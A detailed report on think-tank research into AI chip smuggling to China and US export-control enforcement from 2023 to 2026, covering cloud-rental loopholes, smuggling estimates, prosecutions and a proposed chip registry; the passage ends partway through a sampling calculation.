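# CNAS research on AI chip smuggling and export-control enforcement, 2023–2024

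## What did the chip controls cover, and why did cloud rental fall outside them?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. These processors, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, are specialised for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the requirement as part of the broader Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The requirement is meant to keep advanced computing power away from China's military and security services. Chinese buyers could soon get around the controls by having chips smuggled in through third countries or by renting time on chips abroad from a cloud provider.

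The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, published research on both routes in 2023 and 2024. Tim Fist, an engineer who had worked on AI hardware before turning to policy, contributed to most of it. He later joined the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Fist led *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (24 October 2023) with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Grunewald led an updated version in 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the smuggling papers. Onni Aarne led *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), on security features inside chips, with Fist and Caleb Withers as co-authors. Fist returned to that subject with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (11 December 2024).

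Fist published most of his writing on the cloud elsewhere, with co-authors from other institutions. The shortest introduction to it is *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, a June 2023 Foreign Policy article by Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider. It drew on press reports that blacklisted Chinese organizations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had gained access to restricted chips through both smuggling and cloud rental.

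### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score a little under 5,000 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. This provision matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

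Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. The A800 was an A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with a similarly slowed connection. Both kept their processing power but fell below the limit on data transfer speed, and Nvidia legally sold them to China for about a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this on 17 October 2023 with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of connection speed. The rule kept the measure of processing power, renamed "total processing performance" (TPP), and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence. So did exports to some forty further countries from which chips might travel on to China, and exports to any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another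 country under a US arms embargo. BIS also asked for public comments on two matters it had left open: cloud access to controlled chips and security features in the hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the next large rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on 2 December 2024. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, discussed it with two analysts that day and divided it into three parts. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of a chip like the H100. It claimed jurisdiction over chipmaking machines from almost any country if they contained a single chip made with American tools, though machines shipped from Japan or the Netherlands were exempt. It also added many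 Chinese companies to the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. These measures concerned China's ability to make its own AI chips far more than its ability to smuggle Nvidia's.

The October 2023 rule came a week before the CNAS smuggling paper, and the December 2024 rule came nine days before the CNAS hardware paper, so neither paper can have prompted the rule it followed.

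In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. For the first time, it also controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The framework took effect on publication, but the bureau gave exporters 120 days to comply. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. It remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

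The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, officials review exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and is about six times as powerful as the best chip that China could previously buy legally. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users, the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory (where they incur a 25 percent tariff), and the buyer must disclose prospective remote users. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. Beijing reportedly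 tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips.

By December 2026, a chip like the H200 could go to China with a licence. The ban on selling China the most advanced American chips remained in place, as Tang (2026) reported in mid-November in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The most recent change was in the treatment of chips that never go to China.

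### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that placed the provision of computing capacity over a network outside the EAR. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that an export happens when goods, software or technology cross a border. A customer who rents a chip sends in data and gets back results, but the chip stays where it is.

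Fist worked out what this meant for AI chips with Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Emily Weinstein, in two posts for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in May and June 2023. The EAR control particular items, uses and users, but all of these controls attach to goods, software and technology, so none of them covers a service. BIS also regards a cloud provider's customer, not the provider, as the exporter. That left only the US persons controls, which restrict what American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States, may do in support of a forbidden activity. These controls apply even when no goods move, but only to people who know what they are supporting.

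One of the posts' examples was an Alibaba Cloud data centre in Virginia. Alibaba is Chinese, but chips that it buys for Virginia never leave the country, so no export takes place and Alibaba needs no licence. If it then rents those chips to a customer in Beijing, BIS could arguably write a rule against the rental, because any company located in the United States counts as a US person, but it had not done so. Such a rule would probably achieve little, according to the posts, because it would probably depend on either a sales team on American soil or, less plausibly, American employees who knew which customers were using the controlled chips.

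If the data centre is instead in Indonesia and owned by a French company such as OVHcloud, the company is not a US person. If no American takes part in the sale, CSET concluded, the United States has no control over it, and neither does any ally, because no other country has an equivalent of the US persons controls. If an American employee does take part, whether the sale is legal depends on the customer. Since January 2021 the EAR have forbidden US persons to support the intelligence arms of certain foreign militaries or work on weapons of mass destruction. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS clear authority to restrict support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general, but BIS had not used it by the time of the second post. An American who knowingly sold OVHcloud capacity to a Chinese police agency was therefore probably within the rules.

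The paper nevertheless advised against banning cloud services to all of China. A ban would burden only American companies and workers, and a foreign provider could avoid it by taking Americans off its China sales team. Cloud providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used, so BIS could punish a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had known. And a Chinese developer without access to the best chips could rent or buy a larger number of weaker, uncontrolled ones and get similar total computing power.

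They were more favourable to a narrower rule that would stop US providers from serving Chinese military, security and intelligence users on any chip, advanced or not. Users could evade this rule in much the same ways. It would also be hard to apply, because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology towards military ends, makes it "nearly impossible", they wrote, to be confident that a given Chinese company is purely commercial. This concession weakens their recommendation, because a rule aimed only at military users will miss many of them if nobody can tell them from the rest.

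### "Surgical" limits or a full ban

Fist proposed collecting information first. He told Baksh (2023), in *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access to AI*, that know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers, were "almost certainly a good idea" above some threshold of computing use. He said the rules would show whether Chinese developers were seeking US cloud services at all, and would help to detect customers with links to military intelligence. He would support giving the government vast powers over the cloud, but would want it to use them only in particular cases. He called this approach "surgical", in contrast to that of people who wanted to cut China off from every part of the AI supply chain, including chips and cloud.

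A day later, Heim and Egan (2023) sent BIS a fuller version of the same idea in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They pointed out that an exporter loses control of a chip once it has shipped, while a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already measures usage for billing. They proposed identity checks for customers above a high threshold, initially 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training a model, more than any existing model had then used. Providers would refuse customers on the Entity List. The Commerce Department would collect totals by region every six months, partly to catch customers who split a large job among several providers to stay under the threshold. If the next generation of models turned out to be dangerous, the government could widen the restrictions quickly.

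The argument for waiting is good, but it has one flaw. Closing an account stops the customer's next training run but does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

CSET also advised BIS against controls on American cloud companies, but on more empirical grounds. It said that probably very few Chinese organisations were seeking controlled chips through US providers while the gap between Chinese and foreign chips remained small. It was more worried about Chinese providers' own data centres abroad, but thought the headquarters test of October 2023 had dealt with that channel.

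In March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and six colleagues, extended the idea from export control to the regulation of AI in general. It proposes that cloud providers secure models against theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers claim, and cut off those who break the rules. The authors argue that a provider can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and measure the run's size, from billing information and basic hardware data without looking at the customer's code. Determining finer details, such as which data went into the training, would require access to the customer's code and data. The authors accept that developers may move to countries with laxer rules unless other governments adopt similar ones.

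The first argument for a full ban is consistency. If a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, it is odd to let the same company rent it by the hour. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that a ban would make chip licences a stronger bargaining tool, since Beijing would have no other source of comparable computing power. Thresholds are also easy to evade. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened calculated that if a customer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would then cover ordinary researchers and start-ups.

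Tan weighs this against three concerns. China could retaliate through rare earths, data centres in Southeast Asia would probably turn to Chinese chips, and American intelligence agencies, which can legally collect information on foreigners from US cloud providers, would lose a possible source of intelligence. How much they learn that way is not public, so the importance of the last point is hard to judge.

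### What Chinese companies turned out to be renting

Very little data was available during the 2023 debate, but there is more now. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents and found that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, had used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service. Tan gives larger examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips.

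There is only a rough figure for the total. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If those reports are right, it calculates, this would raise China's supply of advanced computing power in 2026 by about 60 percent. Even a fraction of that amount would mean that CSET's term "minimal" described 2023 but no longer applies. CSET had said that its judgement depended on the small gap in chip performance.

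Much less is known about rental inside the United States. Tan thinks that it probably happens, but that Chinese companies prefer third countries, where the US government has less power to monitor them.

### From know-your-customer rules to the rule of November 2026

The federal know-your-customer rule for cloud providers never took effect. President Trump called for one in an order he signed in January 2021, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large models, and the Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In spring 2026, a CNAS fellow wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers. The Cloud Security Act, a bill of June 2026, would require less of providers than the proposed rule. It would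 let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Congress has come closer with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the export control statute and remove the doubt the 2009 opinion created. A first version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it as of mid-November 2026. The Senate's own text is narrower. IAPS thinks it is too narrow because it covers renting raw computing power but not managed services on which a customer can train a model just as well. The House text is broad enough that it might also let BIS control access to American AI models.

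The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, regulates the export of chips to data centres, not the rental of their computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS decides each application case by case, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The same rule finally repealed the diffusion framework.

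Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. At about 36,000 per B200, Tencent's 15,000 chips total about 45 times the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, but a customer who rents smaller amounts from several unconnected providers would seem to stay below the threshold, a weakness that Tang and Tran's working group had described. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

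The rule shows that the 2023 posts described the law too narrowly when they said it could reach cloud rental only through US persons. That was true of the service itself, but BIS could always have attached conditions to the export of the chips that provide it, as Tan had noted in May 2026. The French-owned data centre in Indonesia now needs a licence for new controlled chips whether or not an American works there, and exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers. The rule therefore uses chip export controls to impose much of the know-your-customer duty that Fist had asked for.

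The new rule does not appear to cover Alibaba's data centre in Virginia, because a chip that an American seller delivers there is still not an export. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would give Chinese companies a reason to rent inside the United States instead. Closing that route is the one change in the Remote Access Security Act that BIS could not make on its own.

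## How many chips were smuggled, and how well have the estimates held up?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every figure for the trade comes from models, press reports or prosecutions. The modeling began at IAPS, where Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, asked how someone would smuggle controlled chips in large numbers. They settled on two routes, which CNAS then used in both of its smuggling papers.

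On the first route, smugglers set up many shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. Each one poses as a plausible small customer, such as a start-up or trading firm, and buys a small lot from one of Nvidia's distributors. The smugglers relabel the chips as an uncontrolled product and send them, probably by air, to a trading company in China. If investigators close one shell company, the smugglers can cheaply open another.

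The second route needs only a few companies, but they must do real business. Smugglers set up a working cloud provider in Indonesia or Thailand, for example, and order thousands of chips directly from Nvidia or a server maker. They ship most of the chips to China and keep the rest running for paying customers in rented data centre space. If they didn't, a supplier might notice that the data centre drew little power and that nobody requested repairs.

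Transport hardly limits either route. Grunewald and Aird calculated that an Airbus A380 could carry, by weight, about 550 eight-chip servers, or 4,400 H100s. The hard part is buying that many chips without arousing suspicion.

### The forecasts of 2023

Grunewald and Aird guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, with a 95 percent interval from 25 to 5,000. For 2025, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation of each route, repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from assumed ranges. This gave estimates of 1,500 chips (10 to 190,000) for shell companies and 14,000 (900 to 210,000) for cloud fronts. Their overall estimate was 5,500 (150 to 200,000) if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle chips on a large scale and the US government did nothing new to stop them. They set it well below the cloud figure partly because they suspected that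 smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

The inputs were mostly educated guesses. For the cloud route, the researchers assumed about two front companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80 percent of them. For the other route, they took the 21 distributors that Nvidia listed in ten likely countries, gave each a 60 percent chance of selling to smugglers at any time, and assumed the number of distributors would grow by a factor of 1.7. Each distributor would serve three shell companies, and each shell company would buy 100 chips a year. Multiplying the central values for this route gives about 6,300 chips, four times the published 1,500, so the simulation presumably included something missing from the list of assumptions. The gap is small compared with the interval of 10 to 190,000 chips.

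Three weeks later, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) repeated the guess of "hundreds" for 2023 but said the number might reach the low thousands. Fist and Grunewald thought that a concerted effort could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. They offered the numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible". For 2024, they gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled, again if smugglers made a concerted effort.

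Reporting from the time fits the low figure for 2023. Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China for the Reuters article *Inside China's high-end Nvidia AI chip black market*. All could get small numbers of A100s, but only one could get H100s. Two vendors in Shenzhen asked $20,000 per A100, twice the usual price. The vendors bought surplus stock from large American orders or imported through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Reuters could not estimate the total.

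The 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips that Fist, Heim and Schneider reported in China that June were almost certainly not all smuggled. Their Foreign Policy article gives the figure in the same sentence as a claim that small Chinese businesses were smuggling chips through neighbouring countries, so it seems to contradict the estimate of "hundreds" smuggled in one year. But Grunewald and Aird cite the same range as an estimate of every A100 in China in May 2023, and point out that most would have arrived legally before the controls of October 2022. In Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 3* (2023), Yin Qi, the chief executive of the AI company Megvii, also complained that China had only about 40,000 A100s. Another estimate from May 2023 put the total at 200,000.

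The low figure for 2023 also depended on legal sales of the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird believed smuggling would almost disappear if enough of those chips were on sale, but BIS ended the sales thirteen days after the IAPS report.

### What journalists found in 2024

In July 2024, ChinaTalk's *Does A100 Smuggling Matter?* still quoted Fist's estimate as roughly 10,000 chips a year. The article was prompted by a Wall Street Journal investigation that had found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they called Nvidia chips. Some offered servers of eight chips for about $300,000, Semafor reported, and a student had been paid $600 to carry six chips through Singapore customs. ChinaTalk reasonably inferred that if minor sellers on a second-hand website could get entire servers, much bigger operators must be behind them. In August the New York Times described deals worth up to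 $103 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*.

The Information, a technology news site, published the most detailed case that month. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, retell it step by step:

1. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's best chip, for $120 million.
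2. It placed the order with a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company to hide its nationality.
3. The broker gave the shell company a local website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre where Nvidia's staff could inspect the chips.
4. Some weeks later, the chips left the data centre for China.

An order of this size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by a research group that tracks AI computing power. Nvidia checked that the customer had installed the equipment properly, and a rented room was enough to pass.

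The case combines features of both modelled routes. The buyer was a shell company with no business, as on the first route, but it bought in bulk and borrowed a data centre for cover, as a cloud front would. In one order, it bought 24 times what the 2023 model assumed a shell company would buy in a year. The account is based on interviews, including one with a broker who called himself William.

### Where the figure of 140,000 comes from

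In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. They compared the smuggled chips with about a million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and sold there legally, and with Huawei's own AI chips. Their Huawei figure was based partly on how many chips the company could assemble from parts already made in Taiwan, so the smuggled share would be higher if Huawei had not yet assembled them all.

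The model of the shell-company route had changed. In 2023 it counted purchases abroad, and now it counts sales in China: the number of sellers multiplied by the chips each one sells. The number of sellers runs from 38 to 150, centred on the 70 or so that the Wall Street Journal had found. Monthly sales run from 17 to 1,000 chips per seller. For ranges this wide the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

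75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

For the cloud route, they assumed one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. The same arithmetic gives a little over 60,000 chips. But they put the chance that smugglers used both routes in 2024 at only 20 percent, compared with 75 percent for shell companies alone and 5 percent for the whole framework being wrong, so shell companies account for most of the estimated 140,000.

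That makes the result depend on how much an average seller sells. The top of the range for average sales is nearly sixty times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. The bottom of the sales range matches the press evidence, which Grunewald and Fist averaged to get about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month. Seventy sellers at that rate would move 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the published median and close to the forecast they had made in 2023. The other nine-tenths of the median come from the assumption that average sales might be as high as 1,000 chips a month. With a ceiling of 200 a month, the midpoint total drops to about 52,000.

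They set the ceiling high because some reports mentioned regular orders in the hundreds, and three single deals came to 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those three deals add up to 9,200 chips, so a total of 14,000 would leave fewer than 5,000 for everyone else, and the press average is surely too low. A few large dealers can pull the true average far above the typical seller's sales. But 1,000 a month is surely too high. Seventy-five sellers at that rate would have sold 900,000 chips in a year, roughly half the H100s that Nvidia was planning to make in 2024. Journalists also notice big deals more than small ones, as the paper acknowledges.

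Grunewald and Fist had a second number that seemed to support the first. They searched two Chinese shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, and the forum Baidu Tieba, and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single chips. Where sellers disclosed their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single chips:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This agrees with the model, but the data are too weak for the agreement to count for much. Only some listings on Baidu Tieba, and none elsewhere, gave stock figures, so the total extrapolates from a few sellers' claims to all 132. Twelve hundred chips make 150 servers, worth $45 million at the price the Wall Street Journal reported. A forum seller is more likely to be advertising what a supplier might deliver than stock on hand, and in that case several sellers may be offering the same chips. The paper warns that some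 listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and that the largest deals would never appear on a public site. It uses the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and they can't support much more than that.

Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but their simulation supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that the number is more likely than not above 100,000. They also admit that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

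### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the country's total. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 alone was 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | Year covered | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
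| CNAS, October 2023 | 2024 | 12,500 | hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Grunewald and Aird, October 2023 | 2025 | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The agreement for 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on CNAS's inputs. Epoch AI blends two estimates, one of chips on sale inside China and one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains abroad. For the first, it multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, as CNAS did, and uses the CNAS ranges for 2024: 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year (the CNAS monthly range times twelve). If 1,000 chips a month is too high a ceiling, both studies' estimates are too high.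 The analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS figure to 2025, so that estimate is not an independent check either.

For the second half of the study, Epoch AI gathered new evidence from indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips. It reduced this count to allow for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. A 25 percent discovery rate means multiplying the reduced count by four, but the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 across the full range, and Epoch AI concedes that it cannot tell from the evidence which end is closer to the truth.

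### Allegations and convictions

Two cases supply more than four-fifths of the 157,000 chips, and in Epoch AI's account both were still allegations.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that those servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. The prosecutors' most specific claim is that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of that total.

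Even the smaller sum suggests that the 2023 forecast was too low. At the same price per chip, $510 million buys about 16,000 chips, three times what Grunewald and Aird had expected for all of 2025. Epoch AI's median for that year is also above the top of the forecast's 95 percent interval. But Grunewald and Aird wrote before BIS banned the A800 and H800, and before it restricted the H20 in April 2025, and both steps gave buyers more reason to smuggle.

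The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, though its model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. If they did reach China, Megaspeed would be the kind of cloud front that IAPS had imagined. The missing chips are about 37 percent of Megaspeed's imports, slightly below the lowest share that CNAS had assumed such a front would divert.

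The remaining cases cover fewer than 30,000 chips. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over $390 million of servers sent to Malaysia. Two entries in Epoch AI's database total exactly that amount and about 15,600 chips. Two American cases are smaller. ALX Solutions involved about 1,600 H100s, and Janford Realtor involved 400 A100s. The firmest entry is for Hao Global, because Epoch AI cites a plea deal as the basis for believing that the company's 1,776 H100s reached China. Those H100s make up about 1 percent of the chips in the database.

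These cases allow a rough test of the 2024 figures. The Singapore servers and the three large deals that journalists described come to about 25,000 chips, probably most of them from 2024. If the allegations are right and the chips arrived, smuggling that year was at least double the forecast of 12,500. The median of 140,000 would be right only if about one in six smuggled chips came to light. That is possible, but it rests on the same kind of guess as Epoch AI's detection rate.

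Repair volumes and prices provide evidence that does not depend on counting sellers or cases. The Decoder, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that at least a dozen companies in Shenzhen repair A100s and H100s. One handles up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200. Some of the A100s will have been bought legally before the ban, but Nvidia never sold the H100 legally in China. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests plentiful supply. A100 servers have since roughly tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, as American enforcement and a Chinese customs freeze on legal chips cut off supplies.

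### What Nvidia has admitted

In these years, Nvidia spoke more about its own conduct than about the size of the trade. In 2023 it told Ye and colleagues that it did not allow exports of the A100 or H100 to China and would act against any customer who broke the law. It later said it required partners to "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade would be a burden on its business. Super Micro also said it followed all US export requirements.

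On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. Nvidia and the Justice Department were both investigating Megaspeed, but Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips affects almost a third of the chips in Epoch AI's database.

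## Why could BIS not find diverted chips, and what would a registry have changed?

BIS could more easily determine whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China if it had a list of where every exported chip should be. It had no such list when CNAS proposed one in October 2023, and relied instead on exporters to screen their customers and on its own staff to inspect a small sample of exports.

### How BIS checks on exports

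Exporters do most of the screening. Before a sale, they compare the buyer with government lists of restricted organisations and look for warning signs, such as a company that appeared soon after a new ban. For some sales, BIS carries out an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer to confirm that the business is real and find out what happened to the goods. BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, nine-tenths of them after shipment and the rest before it decided on a licence. Kevin Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that BIS had made more than 1,500 checks the previous year, the most ever, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025).

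*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that in about a quarter of checks, BIS finds a violation or a false statement, or cannot trace the company or the goods. BIS can then add the buyer to a public list of unverified companies or to the Entity List, and it can take action against the exporter. The maximum civil fine is about $365,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

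The checks cover every kind of controlled good, and BIS has few people to make them. In 2024 it had 11 export control officers in nine countries. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that a single officer handled inspections, investigations and company contacts for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, although much of the smuggling they had modelled runs through that region. Pairs of agents visited each country outside any officer's area every two or three years, making 25 to 30 checks in a week.

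BIS received $191 million in both 2024 and 2025. Its export enforcement budget was about $55 million in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press.

The agency's computer systems were also poor. The core systems date from 2006, and Senate staff who examined them in August 2024 found that a licensing officer could search for only one company at a time. In some fields, a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". Smugglers can set up a new shell company online in hours or days. The agency also had two Mandarin speakers on its staff, up from one the year before, according to Hammond's *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024).

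Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could generally buy controlled chips without a US licence, so BIS often had no application that named the customer. More staff alone would not have solved this problem, because inspectors cannot look for a chip without knowing who should have it.

### Why exporters did not ask

Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips were better placed than BIS to find out where the chips went, but the law gave them little reason to try. Prosecutors can convict an exporter only if they prove that it broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving that the exporter knew about the violation, but Grunewald and Fist say BIS is reluctant to do so.

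BIS can seek heavier fines for a "knowing" violation. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" of a violation, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. But BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had never brought a case on that basis. A supplier therefore ran little risk by asking few questions. If it investigated a customer, it might lose the sale and might learn something that prosecutors could later use against it.

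BIS also left companies to design their own compliance programmes. It offered to review them, but between October 2021 and May 2024 it reviewed only four semiconductor-related companies' programmes. The subcommittee was investigating ordinary chips found in Russian weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about Nvidia. Exporters did have some reasons to be careful. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, $300 million for supplying Huawei. Widespread smuggling could also lead the government to extend the chip ban to more countries, which would reduce Nvidia's legal sales.

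### The proposal of October 2023

Fist and Grunewald wanted BIS to keep a registry of who owned each exported controlled chip. Exporters would have to supply this data to get a licence, which BIS would normally grant, and owners would have to report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would pick some chips at random from the registry and order their owners to present them at short notice.

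The cheapest way to inspect a chip was by post. The owner would send it to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world, where an employee would read its identity number, look for signs of tampering and check the package to see where it had been sent from. The office would return the chip within a day or two. The deadline for sending a chip had to be too short for anyone to bring it back from China first. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate that owner and the previous ones, visit the premises or block further purchases.

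BIS would not need to inspect many chips, because the aim was to detect smuggling on a large scale and not to find every missing chip. Suppose that *S* chips are in the registry and *N* of them are missing. A chip drawn at random is in its proper place with probability 1 − *N*/*S*. If BIS draws *n* chips, the probability that all of them are in place, and so that BIS notices nothing, is

(1 − *N*/*S*)<sup>*n*</sup>

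To be confident of noticing with probability *p*, BIS needs this to be no more than 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

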